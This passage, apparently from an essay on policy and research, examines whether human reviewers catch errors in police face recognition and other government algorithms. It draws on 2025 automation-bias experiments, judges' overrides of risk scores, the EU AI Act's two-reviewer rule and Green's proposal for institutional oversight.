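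The real benefit would probably be smaller, because both reviewers look at the same two faces, and some strangers look alike to almost everyone. If the two always made the same mistakes, 50 false alerts would get through, as with one reviewer. Howard and colleagues also suggest that similar facial features may mislead both software and people. If so, the false alerts that reach a reviewer would include many of the ones people find hardest to catch.

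The word "separately" in Article 14(5) matters because a second reviewer who knows that a colleague has approved a match is likely to approve it too. The volunteers were swayed as much by labels they thought came from a person as by those they thought came from a computer, although more of them said they distrusted other people's judgement. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* also lists colleagues' earlier decisions among the information that may bias an expert. An operator could hide the first reviewer's answer from the second, but both would usually know that the software had found a match, and that could still sway them.

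### Two experiments from 2025

A reviewer might be more independent if she had to decide before seeing the computer's answer. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, used this arrangement with 129 people recruited online. Each participant saw 78 pairs of faces, each for two, five or ten seconds. After each pair disappeared, participants answered, saw a simulated face recognition system's answer, and answered again. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

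The advice raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%. Participants corrected 1,513 wrong answers after seeing that the system disagreed, and gave up 138 right answers when the system was wrong. But they would have scored 92.3% by accepting every answer from the system. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* explains that a person and a computer could together do better than either alone if the person corrected the computer's errors and deferred to it when her own judgement was wrong. Instead, Hua's participants often rejected good advice and accepted bad advice.

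These scores are an incomplete guide for police. Accuracy treats missed and false matches as equally bad, but only a false match can send officers after an innocent person. A reviewer who reduces overall accuracy may therefore still be worth having if she prevents enough wrongful stops. Half of the pairs in the experiment were true matches, whereas in many alert systems most alerts are false. Participants also could not look at the faces again after seeing the advice, but real reviewers usually can.

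Investigators searching for an unknown suspect have a harder task, because they choose from several candidates, all of whom may be innocent. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) showed 149 people a real security image and photographs of three similar-looking men, who were presumably innocent, and randomly assigned the men confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants thought the man with the highest score looked most like the suspect, but they were no more likely to pick him. Of the participants, 110 picked one of the three men, and only 37 said none was the suspect.

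The scores therefore did less harm than the list, which led about three in four participants to choose someone. This supports the complaint in Dillon's case that choosing a lookalike adds little to the software's match. In a second task, participants were most likely to pick the man who had supposedly committed similar crimes, although the researchers had assigned that detail at random too. An investigator who sees a candidate's criminal record beside his photograph could make the same mistake. Most participants did badly on questions about what they had read, so they may have been less careful than a detective would be.

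### Police officers, call screeners and judges

Both 2025 experiments used members of the public, and there is much less evidence about police. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites research by Fussey and Murray on live face recognition in London, where officers judged the system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. The Met's more recent figures are better. Officers let four of the ten wrongly flagged people pass, but the figures do not show whether they did so because they had spotted the error.

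Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, offer a more encouraging example. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, software predicts how likely the child is to be removed from home within two years, and staff use the prediction to help decide whether to investigate. According to Green, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that staff were able to override many of the software's errors.

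American judges also override software often, but with worse results. Many courts use a risk score to help decide whether to release a defendant before trial. Green reports that judges frequently detain people whom the software recommends releasing. He also reports that judges often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score, citing three studies, including Albright's (2019) of Kentucky judges.

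Suppose software recommends releasing 1,000 Black and 1,000 white defendants with identical scores. If judges override the recommendation for 15% of the Black defendants and 10% of the white ones, they will detain 150 Black and 100 white people. The software treated both groups alike, so the whole difference comes from the judges' overrides.

Reviewers could have the same effect on police alerts if they dismissed doubtful ones more readily when the person looked white. Neither an audit of the software nor an audit of stops alone would detect this. The operator would also have to keep the dismissed alerts, and few operators in the earlier cases have published anything about those.

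### Why some checks catch more mistakes

The most useful checks draw on information that the software did not have. An Allegheny screener can consider what the caller said. Roseville's staff can check the car itself and call the agency that listed it. West Fargo's police declined to seek charges against Lipps because, according to her complaint, nothing corroborated the match. By contrast, the volunteers in the face experiments had only the kind of evidence the software had already used.

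But independent information isn't enough. Judges have plenty of it, including the charge and both sides' arguments, yet their overrides can still be biased. They also have a reason to err towards detention. Like school staff who fear missing a gun, they can avoid most of the blame by choosing the harsher option.

The operator can also make it harder to reject a system's output than to accept it, or the reverse. Allegheny County has required written reasons and a supervisor's approval for overrides. This discourages careless overrides, but it also makes a doubtful score easier to accept than to reject. A police force that wanted to prevent wrongful stops could do the opposite and ask for reasons when an officer acts on an alert.

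Giving reviewers more time helps, but less than one might expect. Hua's participants changed their answers on 17.7% of pairs they had seen for two seconds and 14.8% of those they had seen for ten. When the system was wrong, its advice reduced their accuracy by 44% after two seconds and 31% after ten, although that difference could be due to chance, since the system made only six errors. Howard's volunteers had unlimited time, but the labels still influenced them. In Fargo, the detective had weeks, and that did not prevent the error. Extra time helps most when the reviewer uses it to get new information, such as bank records.

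Training has a mixed record. Hua and colleagues note that specialist facial examiners do better than novices, but that people who compare faces for a living are not necessarily better at it. Choosing the right people may matter more. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, participants who were already good at comparing faces tended to do best with a computer's help. Yet *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement* reports that researchers still disagree about how to identify "super-recognisers", people who are exceptionally good with faces. The AI Act requires "necessary competence" but does not say how to test for it.

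Simple warnings may also help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that such warnings make people less likely to adopt an AI system's biases. Green cites earlier research in which training and explicit instructions to verify a machine's output reduced automation bias but did not eliminate it.

Any improvement may also fade as reviewers get used to the system. Adensamer and colleagues describe a laboratory study in which people had to spot faulty advice from a system that had previously worked well. Every participant checked the system less thoroughly than they should have. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports the opposite drift in Kentucky, where a study by Stevenson found that judges at first adjusted to the risk scores but later returned towards their old habits. A test of reviewers in their first month may therefore be a poor guide to how they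 will behave a year later.

### Green's case against relying on human review

Green examined 41 laws, policies and official guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty of them restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stressed that staff could use their judgement, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that each approach fails. An agency can get around restrictions on "solely" automated decisions by having someone approve every result. Staff who are free to override the software often do so for bad reasons. None of the documents defines "meaningful", and the measures they propose, such as explaining how the software reached its result, can make people trust wrong answers more.

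Green also sees a contradiction in asking people to supervise software that agencies bought because it predicts better than people do. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consider a risk score at sentencing on condition that they used their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that a score is useless if it isn't allowed to change any decision, and needs to be reliable if it does change them.

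Green's more serious charge is that when a policy assigns the final decision to a person, the agency can take credit for the software's successes and blame that person for its failures. His example is Detroit's wrongful arrest of Robert Williams. The three companies behind the system blamed the investigators. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and said that face recognition had not failed. The department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. But the chief had also said that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and he and his colleagues had chosen to use it.

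Front-line staff seldom have any say in that choice. Adensamer and colleagues point out that employees often remain responsible for decisions after their managers introduce software, even though the managers also expect them to work faster. Green takes Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone further, arguing that a legal requirement for human review can itself create one, because it specifies in advance who should have caught the mistake.

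Several of the earlier cases fit this argument. Flock told Joel Feder that human errors had caused his stop, although its software had presented a partial match as a complete one. But requiring a human check does not always protect leaders and vendors. Detroit had to settle with Williams, and the Kenwood students are suing both Omnilert and the principal.

Green's claim that people can't reliably oversee software is also too broad for police alerts. By the department's own account, Roseville's staff caught the misread plates before anyone was stopped, and Baltimore County's safety team cancelled the Kenwood alert. Both were checking something fairly definite, a plate number or an object in a picture. If these agencies had dropped human review, far more false alerts would have led to stops. Green wants agencies to stop assuming that a check works just because a person does it, but he does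 not propose dropping human review.

That is a reasonable objection to the AI Act as well. Article 14(5) requires at least two competent reviewers but sets no limit on how many false matches they may approve. Two employees who approved nearly everything could satisfy the wording if they did so separately and had the right training.

### Making agencies show that the check works

Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable and show evidence that it improves people's decisions. If the agency relied on human review, it would also need evidence that the review works. The agency would have to publish its case and could use the algorithm only after a public review approved it. If an algorithm violated fundamental rights or could not be trusted, adding a human reviewer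 would not make it acceptable. Green puts police face recognition in this category and would ban it.

One can support the test without accepting the ban. The proposal requires the agency to produce the evidence, which is fair because the agency chooses the system and holds most of the records. It would also give an injured person a specific decision to challenge, made by named officials before anything went wrong.

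The evidence would not be hard to collect. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a medical review, recommends recording the doctor's first decision, the software's answer and the doctor's final decision, then counting how often doctors changed a right decision to a wrong one after seeing the software's answer. A police force could do the same with alerts. It could also mix in test alerts whose correct answers it already knows. With about 300 false test alerts, it could estimate the share of false alerts its reviewers accept to within roughly five percentage points. With about 300 for each racial group, it would probably detect a difference in acceptance rates as large as 20% versus 30%.

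Green says better design may improve human review, but he considers it an open question how much. He thinks one promising method is to make people decide before they see the software's answer. Hua's participants did this and still gave up right answers when the system was wrong, most often when they had been guessing. They followed the system's mistakes on 33% of pairs when they had been guessing and 7% when they had been sure. A police force could therefore ask reviewers how confident they are before showing them the software's answer, and not stop anyone when the reviewer was guessing.

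Public approval is the weaker part of the plan. Chicago's voters backed gunshot detection on a ballot that did not mention false alerts, so a vote cannot replace good evidence. An agency could also present a flattering test, so someone other than the agency and the vendor would need to choose the test alerts. They would also need to repeat the test once reviewers were used to the system.
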